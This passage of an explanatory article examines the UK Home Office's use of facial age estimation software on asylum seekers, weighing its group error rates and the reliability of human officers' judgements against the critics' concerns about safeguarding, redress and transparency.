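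The larger ratio does not mean that the higher limit harms West African children. Suppose estimates for 16-year-olds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, centred on 18.5 in one group and 16.5 in another.

| Challenge age | First group classed as adults | Second group classed as adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 58% | 27% | 2 |
| 24 | 1.4% | 0.13% | 10 |

The gap shrinks from 31 children in 100 to about one, although the ratio grows. However, many adults in their early twenties would be treated as children and might be housed with them.

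Human decisions are unreliable too. According to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*, officials assessed 1,885 people as adults between July and December 2025, and later decisions found 17% of them, or about 320, to be children. This figure can't be compared directly with the software's error rates because it is a share of people assessed as adults, while the software's rates are shares of 16-year-olds. To compare officers with the software fairly, the Home Office would have to record officers' judgements and the software's estimates for the same people, then wait for reliable evidence of their ages.

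The Home Office says that officers will make the decision. It says they can treat someone as an adult without further assessment only if two of them independently judge the person to be significantly over 18. This safeguard protects children less if both officers see the same wrong estimate first. A trial should compare decisions made with and without the estimate, especially for the groups on which the software does worst.

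### Speed, consistency and the right to object

Authorities argue that they must decide quickly and that human judgement is itself unreliable. Grother points out that face recognition outperforms people at comparing strangers' faces, particularly when the people are tired or under time pressure. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, cites a 2025 inspection that found officers' age decisions inconsistent. The Home Office says that software is quicker and cheaper than X-rays or MRI scans, and gives repeatable results.

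Repeatable results can still be wrong in the same way for every member of a group. EIN's *Human Rights Watch* reports that Human Rights Watch called the UK plan to use facial age estimation at the border "cruel and unconscionable", partly because trauma and violence can make children look older. Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border* reports that the British Association of Social Workers warned of "major safeguarding mistakes". Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that similar bias affects all the algorithms in NIST's test, and that the bias in its own algorithm is low compared with software of similar accuracy.

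Critics also object to the imbalance of power. An asylum seeker can hardly refuse a photograph, and a visa applicant may live thousands of kilometres from a court that could hear an appeal. The AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but EU or national law can restrict it. The explanation may also come too late to be much use to someone who has already missed a flight or spent weeks in adult accommodation.

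The authorities' case is strongest for one-to-one verification, because the correct answer is usually easy to establish and an officer can let a wrongly rejected traveller through within minutes. Their case is weaker for age estimation, where reliable evidence of a person's age may arrive months later or never. It is weakest for risk scores, because nobody knows how many targets went undetected.

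Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the exact rules would help smugglers avoid them. But a border agency could publish how many people its system flags, how many flags prove wrong and how these figures differ between groups, without disclosing the rules or the names on a list.
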